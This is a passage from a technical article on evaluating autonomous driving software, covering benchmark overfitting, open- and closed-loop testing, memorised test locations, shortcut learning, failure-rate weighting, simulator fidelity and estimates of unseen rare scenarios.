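Recht and colleagues suggested that image benchmarks may have survived repeated use because researchers trained all their models on the same fixed training set, which limits how far a model can adapt to the test. Developers who add failed scenarios to the training data give up that protection, which puts them closer to the agents with access to the validation data. The 32 tokens that can hold a recipe such as a larger network with a slower learning rate are too few to describe 500 repaired scenarios. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for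 Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper on generative AI, ranks leakage of test data as the most important pitfall in evaluation. It treats a test as leaked once anyone has shared the data online or sent it to a model, so by that standard a driving suite has leaked after its first run.

A count of files can also make a test suite look much larger than it is. Ten thousand stored scenarios may come from a few hundred drives, just as the 4,000 brain recordings came from seven people. The minimum that Roelofs and colleagues suggest is for independent examples.

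The benchmark studies also measured something different from what a safety argument needs. Researchers comparing two models can use a test that overstates both models' accuracy equally, but an approval authority needs to know how often a particular car fails. The best CIFAR-10 model kept its first place on the new images, but its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled. Harder images may explain the whole drop, and a driving suite slightly easier than the road would likewise understate the car's failure rate.

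When failures are rare, a little luck can make software look much safer than it is. Suppose 200 equally good versions each fail one scenario in a thousand, and a team tests them on 10,000 independent scenarios that it has never used for training. Each version should fail about ten. The best of the 200 will typically fail only two or three, so its measured failure rate will be about a quarter of the true one. Its pass rate will be less than a tenth of a percentage point too high.

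## What has happened when vehicles and driving models were judged by fixed tests?

When a car or a driving model does well on a fixed test and worse elsewhere, it may have been adapted to the test, the test may have measured the wrong thing, or the new conditions may simply be harder. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison in which little else changes. Crash tests allow an unusually clean comparison because the same test can be run on either front corner of a car.

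### A crash test and an emissions test

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers, introduced the small-overlap test. A car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph (64 km/h) with only the outer quarter of its front, on the driver's side. Many models did badly at first, so manufacturers strengthened their structures. In 2016 IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating, "good", on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a "good" on the passenger's side. The Toyota RAV4's structure intruded about 13 inches (33 cm) further into the cabin on that side than on the driver's.

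The barrier and speed were the same as in the original test, so harder conditions cannot explain the difference. Manufacturers had adapted the design of these cars to the test. A driver whose RAV4 hits a tree with the strengthened corner gets the full benefit, so this isn't cheating. But the rating covered only the driver's protection, and buyers could learlittle from it about the front passenger's. IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017.

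Volkswagen cheated on the US emissions test for its diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls in full during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by driving the cars on public roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

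A RAV4 responds to a crash the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers made their cars behave differently under test. Learned software can fall between these cases, because a model may pick up cues that reveal a test, such as a familiar junction, without anyone intending it to.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In an open-loop test, a driving model receives a recording of a real drive and proposes a path, which a program scores, traditionally by its distance from the path the human driver took. The proposal does not affect what the model sees next. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the model's commands, so each error changes the next view. Suppose a model heads half a degree too far left at 50 km/h. In the open-loop test, the next frame still shows the road from the human driver's position, so the error stays tiny. In the closed-loop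 test, the car will be 36 cm off its line after three seconds unless the model corrects itself.

Open-loop scores can be high for models that could not drive at all. In 2024 Li and colleagues tested a small network on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives from Boston and Singapore. The network received the car's own motion data, such as speed and acceleration, but no camera images, so it could not detect pedestrians. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) reports that the network's planned positions were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.66 metres for UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model that uses six cameras. This distance was a poor metric because much of the driving in nuScenes is so simple that a car's current motion largely predicts its next three seconds.

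Counting collisions instead of distances doesn't automatically solve the problem. Look tested a hand-written planner on nuScenes with two common definitions of a collision. The planner collided less often than UniAD's planner when the program checked the car's true outline (0.14% against 0.53%), but more often when the program used a coarser box around the car (0.75% against 0.28%). The second result came mostly from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the program put the box in the wrong place.

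The simulator nuPlan, which draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, offers both open-loop and closed-loop tests. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that the two kinds of test could rank planners in opposite orders. A simple network given only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route scored 86 out of 100 in open loop but no more than 54 in closed loop. The Intelligent Driver Model, an old formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead, scored 38 in open loop and about 77 in closed loop.

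Dauner and colleagues then extended the formula into a planner called PDM-Closed, which generates 15 candidate paths, simulates each one and picks the best with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own. It scored 92 to 93 in closed loop, while the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72 to 73. Because PDM-Closed chooses paths by nearly the same criteria as the test, its score is weaker evidence of how well it drives in general. Choosing paths this way is honest optimisation, and Dauner and colleagues described it openly.

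PDM-Closed may also have benefited from the simulated traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, explains that other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the tested car by following the Intelligent Driver Model. In the second case, the other vehicles follow the same formula that PDM-Closed uses to build its candidate paths. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced this traffic with vehicles controlled by a learned model, the scores of hand-written planners fell and those of learned planners rose. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) identified a bias in the other direction, since some of nuPlan's rules reward a planner for staying close to the recorded drive, however well it would otherwise have driven.

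### What a high NAVSIM score requires

NAVSIM, now the main benchmark for end-to-end models, was meant to correct these faults. A model sees one moment of a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds. A program then simulates the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and scores it out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving smoothly. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes this as open-loop testing. NAVSIM's second version comes closer to a closed loop by adding follow-up views. Bench2Drive, which is fully closed-loop, consists of 220 short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator with game-style graphics.

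Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested how much a NAVSIM score depends on seeing the traffic. They replaced the camera images used by DrivoR, a leading model, with memories stored from earlier drives past the same spot. The altered model had information about the road layout and its own motion, but none about the vehicles, pedestrians or traffic lights present at the time. It scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the original and 72.9 for a version with neither images nor memories.

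The altered model could do this because the car's initial motion often indicates what the human driver was about to do. A car already braking near a crosswalk probably needs to keep braking, and a cautious driver can avoid most trouble for four seconds. On Bench2Drive, where cars start from a standstill and routes are longer, the same change cut the share of routes completed without a fault from 30.5% to 9.5%. A model can therefore score highly on NAVSIM without reacting to traffic, which is a weakness in the metric.

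NAVSIM also starts each plan from or near a position that a human driver had reached. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to get themselves through a junction, using 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators that recreate real streets from recordings. Four leading models completed 86 to 95% of the turns on NAVSIM under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a looser rule, the same models passed 9 to 68%, depending on the model and the simulator. Replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100%.

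In nine out of ten failed turns, the car did not hit another vehicle. It usually left the road, hit a roadside object or never took the turn. To find out why, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered junctions that a model normally handled. Depending on the model, a fifth to a third of those turns then failed, but only when the car was rotated towards one particular side. Correcting the heading of the model's plans on failed turns, typically by less than 2 degrees, made about half of them succeed. The models could plan a turn from a human driver's position but could not correct their own small errors, an ability that NAVSIM hardly tests.

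There were also signs of adaptation. Five of the models had a "home" simulator, on which their developers had trained them or reported results. They passed an average of 64% of turns on their home simulator and 36% on the other two. Some had never trained on the home scenes, but their developers may have selected versions by their scores on those scenes, which is enough to cause adaptive overfitting. The comparison can't establish whether this happened, because the models often ran with their developers' own software on the home simulator and with an adapter that Gao and colleagues supplied on the others.

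### Places the model has driven before

Stronger evidence of adaptation comes from the locations of the test scenes. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each of four models twice, once on the original training data and once on data from areas outside the test areas. They then compared both versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on those scenes, but the original versions had often trained on other drives through the same places.

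The three models with cameras scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower in places that were new to them. A network without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points. For DiffusionDrive, the model with the largest drop, the gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed and 0.7 where none had. Two of the models also drew roads that no camera could see then, so they must have memorised them.

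This is unplanned adaptation to the test through the training data. A drop of a few points in score can hide a large increase in failures. DiffusionDrive scored zero, for instance by leaving the road, in 5.4% of scenes when it had trained on the original data and in 10.6% when it had not seen the test locations in training. DrivoR's share rose from 2.7% to 5.5%. The four models still ranked in the same order, as the image classifiers did when Recht and colleagues tested them on new photographs.

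Löwens and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about whether remembering places raises scores. They removed all Pittsburgh scenes from DrivoR's training data and tested it on Pittsburgh in NAVSIM's second version, where its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models on recorded scenes, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one elsewhere. The studies used different models and different images, since NAVSIM's second version partly uses computer-generated views. It is not known whether remembering places also raises scores on such views.

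A similar overlap affected CARLA. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner on data that included the town used for CARLA's official validation routes. Without that town in the training data, the planner's score fell from 28.6 to 13.4. Familiarity with the town probably explains some of the drop, but the town made up almost 40% of the data, so the planner trained without it also learned from less varied examples.

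In July 2024 Business Insider raised the same issue for cars that customers drive. Citing current and former Tesla employees, it reported that the company prioritised footage from Elon Musk's car and from well-known owners, including YouTubers, when training its driving software. It suggested that the software might therefore work better on those people's routes. If so, their videos would be a poor guide to how the software drives elsewhere, much as NAVSIM scores are a poor guide to driving on unfamiliar streets. But Business Insider relied on employees' accounts and did not measure any difference between routes. The reported practice also differs from what Volkswagen did, because Tesla's software would not have to recognise that it was being tested.

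### Familiar scenarios with one thing changed

Many CARLA models are tested on the same types of scenario they trained on. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of routes to examine what such models have learned. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses a standard CARLA scenario and the other changes one element, such as the obstacle or the animal or person crossing the road.

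All seven learned models did worse on the altered routes than on the standard ones, with success rates falling by 22.8% on average. Orion's rate fell least, from 52.0% to 46.0%, but it was already low on the standard routes. Among the four models that were strong on the standard routes, HiP-AD had the smallest drop, from 70.7% to 56.7%. SimLingo fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. TransFuser++, which also uses lidar, had the highest success rate on the altered routes, at 61.1%.

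Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute the failures to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right action in its training data. The clearest example is a construction site that blocks the lane. PlanT 2.0, the planner from their earlier study, receives the exact position of every object from the simulator. It scored 100 on the standard site and 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the road. In the earlier study, the planner had also swerved when they moved the whole site to the opposite lane, where it blocked nothing. It had learned to change lanes in response to cones. Removing cones does not make an obstacle harder to avoid, so the result shows that the planner had adapted to CARLA's scenarios.

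Other changes demanded something new, so the drops in score reflect changed conditions at least as much as adaptation to the test. Scenarios that needed unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting behind pedestrians walking in the lane or stopping at a fully blocked road, cut a combined score by 53.6% on average across the four strong models. Scenarios that needed braking for something that looked unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, cut it by only 7.2%. A hand-written program's score fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the program to handle the new scenarios, so its result shows that the routes were solvable and isn't a fair comparison with the learned models.

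Researchers can also change the test conditions by making another road user more aggressive. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested this, using only situations that a car could still escape. Two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often than on the original scenarios, nearly always by colliding with the aggressive road user. But the failure rate of a simple planner that reacts to traffic also rose, from 1% to 8%, so the scenarios were harder for planners in general.

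### New cities

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five planners with high nuPlan scores in places that nuPlan does not cover. They converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 nuPlan scenarios, with many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's own. The planners received the exact position of everyone on the road, so detection errors could not cause failures. The table gives the results for simulations in which the other traffic repeats its recorded movements.

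| Driver | Method | Score on nuPlan | Score in new cities | New-city scenarios with no at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | – | 96.4 | 90.7 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 89% |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 89% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation of human drivers | 89.9 | 37.5 | 79% |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 89% |
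| PlanTF | Imitation of human drivers | 84.3 | 34.0 | 86% |

Four of the five planners scored within 4 points of each other on the standard test, but those four were up to 36 points apart in the new cities. The best explanation for most of the decline is the change in conditions. PDM-Closed, which has no training drives to remember, still lost 45 points, mainly because it made too little progress through crowded streets. *RAD-LAD* (2026) supports this explanation. It describes a newer hand-written planner that can change lanes and relax its rules when stuck. On nuPlan scenarios with extra obstacles and road users, this planner scored nearly twice as high as the previous best rule-based planner.

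CaRL's score fell least. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for progress, safety and comfort as it tried actions in a simulator. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that this helped because CaRL had practised recovering from its own errors and its rewards did not depend on copying drivers in particular cities, but they could not separate these effects. CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed came from progress; both avoided at-fault collisions in the same share of scenarios.

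These scores also depend on the simulator. When the other vehicles reacted to the tested car instead of replaying their recorded movements, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.7 to 63.0. Canevaro and colleagues had also relaxed several of nuPlan's limits, because safe human driving on narrow, crowded streets lost points under the original ones. With the original limits, the human drivers' score would have dropped to about 65.

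### Gains that carried over

Progress on a fixed benchmark often goes with progress elsewhere. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight methods on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. UniAD came last on both, while SparseDriveV2 was second on NAVSIM and first on Bench2Drive. In a separate group of seven methods, an older measure, distance from the human path, correlated only weakly with closed-loop scores (−0.36), and that result could easily have been chance.

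Two benchmarks can rank methods similarly even when the methods perform much better on one than on the other. DriveSuprim had the highest NAVSIM score of the eight, 93.5, close to a human driver's 94.8, but still failed 40% of the Bench2Drive routes. SafeDrive was third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution, since Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. Eight methods are also a small sample, and the versions tested on the two benchmarks may have had different training data.

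Some trained models have kept their gains in new simulators without further training. The model in *DriveZero* (2026) scored among the best on NAVSIM, and a version trained with additional simulated data scored best of the models compared on HUGSIM, one of the three simulators in the study of turns. *TerraZero* (2026) describes planners that learned by driving among copies of themselves in randomly varied scenes. On recorded scenes from Waymo, a planner trained on Waymo's data scored 0.745 for realism, and one trained on nuPlan scored 0.713. A planner trained on only five artificial CARLA towns did about as well across the datasets as those trained on hundreds of thousands of real scenes. *TerraZero* attributes this to the random variation, but the other road users in these tests only replayed their recorded movements.

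Gao and colleagues showed within one project how the choice of training data affects whether a gain in one simulator carries over to others. They first trained an open-source lane-keeping model on recorded drives. They then let it drive in the AlpaSim simulator and taught it how to return to the human driver's path from each position it reached. Its pass rate on AlpaSim's turns rose from 19% to 76%. It also rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, two simulators the model had not trained in. Most of Odyssey's scenes come from drives that also appear in the AlpaSim training data, so the HUGSIM result is stronger evidence that the gain carries over.

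The researchers next tried to repair the remaining failures by pushing the car off its line at junctions and training the model to recover. The retrained model handled 23 of 27 such pushes, while a control model trained for just as long without the new data handled 14. On ordinary turns, the retrained model did no better than the control in any of the simulators, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower. It had learned to follow the navigation system's route line more closely, and in Odyssey that line can be metres away from the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the model had driven cleanly before the repair, it now managed 2, or 11 when the researchers gave it an accurate line.

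## What does a high pass rate say about risk on the road?

Suppose a developer avoids the problems described so far. Nobody has trained the software on the suite or chosen a version by its score, and the test locations are new to the car. The pass rate is then a fair measure of how the car handles those scenarios, but it doesn't account for how often each one occurs on the road.

### Weighting failures by how often they occur

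Zhao and colleagues define the figure that a safety argument needs as the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario. Imagine drawing one concrete scenario from everything the car will meet within its ODD, so that common situations come up more often than rare ones. The probability of failure, θ, is the share of such draws in which the car fails. If testers sort driving into n classes, such as cut-ins and pedestrian crossings, then

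θ = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ,

where p is the share of real driving scenarios that belong to a class, according to the operational profile, and f is the probability that the car fails in a scenario of that class.

In a simplified world with two classes of scenario, the car ahead brakes gently in 9,999 of every 10,000 scenarios, and in the remaining one a pedestrian steps out between parked vans at night. The suite has 500 tests of each class. Version A of the software always handles the braking car but hits the pedestrian one time in five, so it fails about 100 of the 1,000 tests and has a pass rate of 90%. On the road, its probability of failure per scenario is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 1 in 50,000, so its failure rate in the suite is 5,000 times as high as on the road.

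Version B always avoids the pedestrian but runs into the braking car one time in 1,000. It has a 61% chance of passing the whole suite. On the road, it fails about once in every 1,000 scenarios, 50 times as often as version A. A reviewer who went by the pass rate would choose version B.

Version A's failures may still do more harm, since hitting a pedestrian is usually worse than a low-speed bump. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor define "failure" as a crash, a near miss or something else, so the assessor can calculate a separate probability for each level of harm.

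Even a reviewer who knew the frequencies could not rely on this suite to tell the two versions apart. At 95% confidence, 500 passes without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%. Nearly all driving falls in the braking-car class, so the risk on the road could be as high as 1 in 170 scenarios. To show that it is at most 1 in 50,000, the team would need about 150,000 runs of the common case without a failure. Testers also tend to choose the shortest gaps and highest speeds within each class, and they have to correct for that too, for example by importance sampling.

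Some test failures do not count against the car. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from tools that generate difficult scenarios automatically. AV-Fuzzer produced 192 accidents, but other vehicles were to blame for 151 of them. DoppelTest produced 52 accidents, but only 4 were distinct. The other 48 repeated those 4 with extra objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

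### What full coverage leaves open

Testers often use coverage, the share of a list of situations that they have tested, to decide when to stop. Coverage depends on how they draw up the list. The cut-in scenario in the Japanese framework had 1,950 combinations with one choice of steps and 24,300 when every step was half as large. A team that ran all 1,950 would have 100% coverage on the coarse grid and 8% on the fine one. Zhao and colleagues call this division of continuous quantities arbitrary and count it among the reasons coverage figures lack credibility.

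Full coverage also leaves the residual risk unknown, because it measures which situations the testers tried, not how often the car fails in real driving. If the car brakes too late only when the gap is between 26 and 29 metres, a test grid that steps from 25 to 30 metres never exposes the fault. Zhao and colleagues argue that when to stop testing should depend on how much residual risk the assessors will accept. That is sensible, but it requires an estimate of the risk, which coverage cannot provide.

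### Whether the faults found matter

A team can find and fix many faults without making the car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite E. Adams's 1984 research on large IBM software systems, where over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", which each caused a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. If a program has 60 such faults, fixing all of them prevents about one failure every 83 years. A single fault that causes a failure every five years causes nearly 17 times as many failures as those 60 combined.

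However, a large fleet accumulates years of operation quickly. If 5,000 cars drove around the clock, a bug that causes one failure per 5,000 years of operation would cause about one a year, and 60 such bugs would cause more than one a week. That is too many if the failures can kill people. Adams's data are a good reason not to measure progress by the number of fixes, but they don't justify ignoring rare faults in a large fleet.

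Whether scenario tests or road miles remove more risk depends on where the faults are. Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998). In its simplest form, the car has one fault, which makes it fail with probability q in a random road scenario, and the developers remove the fault as soon as a test exposes it. The fault goes undetected in t random road scenarios with probability (1 − q)^t, so the expected risk after testing is q(1 − q)^t. If each scenario test exposes the fault with probability d, the expected risk after t tests is q(1 − d)^t. For a fault that is equally likely to show up in any class of scenario, as a perception fault might be, scenario tests remove more risk whenever d is greater than q, meaning that they trigger the fault more often than ordinary driving does.

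Other faults affect only one class. Suppose there are 100 classes and the fault appears in 1% of the scenarios in one of them. A team that runs 10,000 tests, 100 per class, has a 63% chance of finding it. If that class makes up 0.1% of real driving, 10,000 random road scenarios include about ten examples, and the chance of finding the fault is about 10%. If the class makes up 10% of driving, they include about 1,000 examples and almost certainly expose the fault. The two methods are equally likely to find the fault when the class makes up 1% of driving, because both then test the class about 100 times. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither scenario testing nor mileage is always better.

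Frankl and colleagues also compare what scenario testing and random testing achieve for the same money. When failures are rare, scenario testing does better if the number of scenario tests, multiplied by the chance that each exposes the fault, exceeds the same product for random tests. A cheap simulated test can be worth running even if it is less likely to expose the fault than a road scenario. When a program has several faults, the method that produces the most failures can still leave it less reliable than the other method would, because the failures may mostly reveal trivial problems.

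The model assumes that every fix works and causes no new failures. This is often wrong for retrained software. For example, after the lane-keeping model learned to recover from pushes at junctions, it failed turns it had previously driven cleanly.

### How faithful the simulation is

A car may fail more or less often in a simulator than on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a check called Risk Estimation Fidelity. Testers estimate the probability of failure once from real driving and once from simulation. The simulator passes if the two estimates differ by less than a tolerance ε, with confidence above 1 − α.

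In the paper's example, a failure is a near miss, and the simulator qualifies if testers can be 95% confident that its near-miss rate is within 2 percentage points of the rate on the road. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). Allowing for chance in both samples, the confidence that the difference is within 2 points is only 83%, so the simulator fails. Running 4,000 simulated scenarios, with 102 near misses, raises the confidence to 91%, which is still too low. The testers then improve the simulator and get 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%), which is just close enough to the road rate to qualify.

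In 50,000 simulated scenarios the car has 1,415 near misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 3.0% for the near-miss rate in the simulator. To estimate the rate on the real road, Zhao and colleagues at first widened this interval by the tolerance on each side, to between 0.7% and 5.0%. The original 500 road scenarios already give an upper limit of 5.0%, so the simulated ones would have added almost nothing to the evidence that the risk is low. The researchers dropped this adjustment when they revised the paper. They now say that testers also need other evidence that the simulator is accurate, such as the quality of its physical models.

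The check is weakest for the rare events that matter most. If the car crashes once in a million scenarios, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no crash, and a simulator in which cars never crash would match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small road sample can lead testers to certify an inaccurate simulator, and that the two estimates can agree even when the car fails in different situations on the road and in simulation. The definition also counts errors in both directions equally, although a hazard the simulator misses is far more dangerous than a simulated failure that never happens on the road.

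### Does passing a hard case imply passing easier ones?

Testers can save a lot of work if a car that passes a difficult test will also pass easier versions of it. The Japanese framework relies partly on this assumption when it concentrates its cut-in tests near the limit of what a careful driver could avoid. Li and colleagues checked the assumption in simulation on eight openly available autopilots, four modular and four end-to-end.

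The car had to merge, change lanes, or cross a junction with yield signs or traffic lights. Another vehicle with priority approached at the speed limit, and a stationary vehicle stood further along the car's own route. The car could wait, or go first if it had time to get through and room to stop afterwards. Li and colleagues used each car's acceleration and braking to calculate how far away the other two vehicles had to be for it to go first safely. Greater distances make the task easier, so an autopilot that succeeds at one pair of distances should also succeed at longer ones.

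Five of the eight autopilots sometimes crashed or broke a safety rule in an easier case after passing a harder one. The table gives these failures as a share of all tests of the same scenario type. It also gives the borderline failures in merging, where the car went first without enough time to get through safely.

| Autopilot | Design | Borderline failures in merging | Failures in easier cases after passing a harder one |
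|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 0.8% | 3.9% (lane change) |
| Autoware | Modular | 18.0% | None |
| Carla | Modular | 9.0% | None |
| LGSVL | Modular | 31.5% | None |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | 5.1% | 1.7% (merging), 3.8% (lane change) |
| MILE | End-to-end | 9.5% | 7.3% (traffic lights) |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | 6.8% | 4.2% (merging) |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | 2.5% | 4.9% (merging) |

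Borderline failures were much more common at junctions with yield signs, where seven of the autopilots had them in 47.5 to 71.5% of tests. But failures in easy cases can matter more on the road. If drivers meet comfortable gaps a hundred times as often as borderline ones, a 4% failure rate in comfortable gaps causes nearly six times as many failures as a 70% rate in borderline ones. A suite of only the hardest cases would miss the failures in comfortable gaps.

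Some autopilots avoided collisions by not doing the task. Autoware, MILE and Transfuser never completed a lane change, so they would have passed a test that counted only collisions. Apollo waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of the merging tests.

An autopilot could fail even when restarted from a point along a run it had completed safely. The Carla autopilot crossed a junction safely from a starting speed of 5 metres per second. When the researchers restarted it from a moment partway through that run, with every vehicle in the same position and at the same speed, it accelerated less and hit the approaching vehicle. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 metres per second than when it reached that speed while braking from 30. All eight autopilots were inconsistent in this way when accelerating, and seven were when braking.

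The percentages show that testers have to check whether a particular system behaves consistently before they assume that one that passes a hard test would also pass easier ones. Li and colleagues believe that engineers could design this consistency into a conventional system, but find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee it in an end-to-end model. The percentages themselves don't apply to commercial robotaxis, which use different software.

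### Situations nobody has listed

All these calculations cover only the scenario types on the testers' list. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, point out that real driving can always produce a new type. The new type can be a combination of ordinary things. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A list that includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs can still miss this combination.

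Testers can estimate how much of future driving will be of types they have never seen. The Good-Turing method, which *STADS* (2018) traces to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes, divides the number of types that occur exactly once in a random sample by the sample size. If a developer randomly samples 10,000 driving episodes and 120 of them are the only examples of their type, the estimated share of new types among future episodes is 120 / 10,000, or 1.2%, which is about one episode in 83.

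We can see why this works by removing one episode from the log at random. The chance that its type appears nowhere in the other 9,999 is 120 in 10,000, since 120 episodes are the only ones of their type. The next episode on the road has nearly the same chance of being a new type, because it is also a random draw compared with a log of earlier episodes.

A single earlier example may not be enough to train or test the software properly. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the idea to types that occur in the data fewer than some minimum number of times. Under the general formula in *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015), the share of future episodes whose type occurs exactly once in the log is twice the number of types that occur exactly twice, divided by the size of the log. If 70 types occur twice, that share is 140 / 10,000, or 1.4%. Including new types, 2.6% of future episodes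 would have types with at most one earlier example.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type of episode. The log will contain few types that occur only once if every cut-in is the same type, but many if a cut-in by a white van at dusk is a type of its own. The method also assumes that future driving resembles the log, so an estimate from Phoenix in summer doesn't apply to Boston in winter. Episodes from the same drive also make the log look more complete than it is.

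Software testers use the same figure as an upper limit on the risk of failure when no test has failed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if any failure would count as a new type of behaviour, the chance that the next test exposes a failure is no higher than the chance that it shows something new. For a car this limit is loose, since 1.2% would allow a failure every 83 episodes. If the types are based on the traffic situation, the figure doesn't limit the risk at all, because a car that has passed many cut-ins can still fail the next one if the gap is shorter.

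### How far fixing rare events can go

New types would matter less if developers could remove most of the danger by fixing each problem as it appeared. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used two imaginary cases to explain why this may not work. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and developers test it for a billion miles.

In the first case, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. The developers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the second case, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. The developers see only about 1% of them. After they fix all the kinds they have seen, the car travels 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

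The two developers would each record about 1,000 surprises, but they could use the Good-Turing method to find out which case they were in. In the first case, almost every kind of surprise recorded would appear more than once, so the estimated share of future surprises that are of a new kind would be close to zero. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only ones of their kind, so the estimated share would be about 99%. The developers would have to keep logging each kind of surprise after fixing it, or the repeats would disappear from the count. Koopman did not claim to know how heavy the tail of rare events is on real roads, and put a question mark beside it on his slide.

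A defender of scenario testing can reply that one fix often covers many related surprises. If the car learns to stop for any large object in its lane, developers don't need to collect examples of sofas, fridges and fallen trees separately. Koopman accepted part of this in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), writing that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help.

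The benefit depends on how many kinds of surprise each fix covers. Suppose that in Koopman's second case each fix covers 100 related kinds. The 100,000 kinds then form 1,000 classes, each of which produces a surprise about once in a billion miles. A billion test miles would expose about 63% of the classes, and fixing those would raise the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles. If each fix covered 1,000 kinds, there would be only 100 classes, as in Koopman's first case.

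Learned software doesn't always generalise that well. The planner that changed lanes for traffic cones but drove into a construction site that had none had learned a much narrower rule than its developers intended. In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that retraining sometimes fails to fix even a known problem. He cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end training makes such problems harder to correct, but calls this speculation.

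Koopman argues that developers will never catch every rare case, and that the risk from the remaining ones has to be acceptable. Robotaxi companies already reduce that risk by having remote staff advise cars that request help. But this works only if the car detects that it needs help, and learned models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

Scenario tests can also help to estimate the remaining risk. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of normal traffic to turn simulated tests of a complete driving system into an accident probability. *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) examines how much uncertainty remains when assessors estimate risk from scenarios based on recorded driving. Such estimates still depend on the traffic data and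 the simulator, but they are much closer than a pass rate to what a regulator needs. A list of scenarios is also useful before testing. Developers could use Virginia Tech's new scenario framework to check whether their training data cover enough real-life situations, according to the university's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026).

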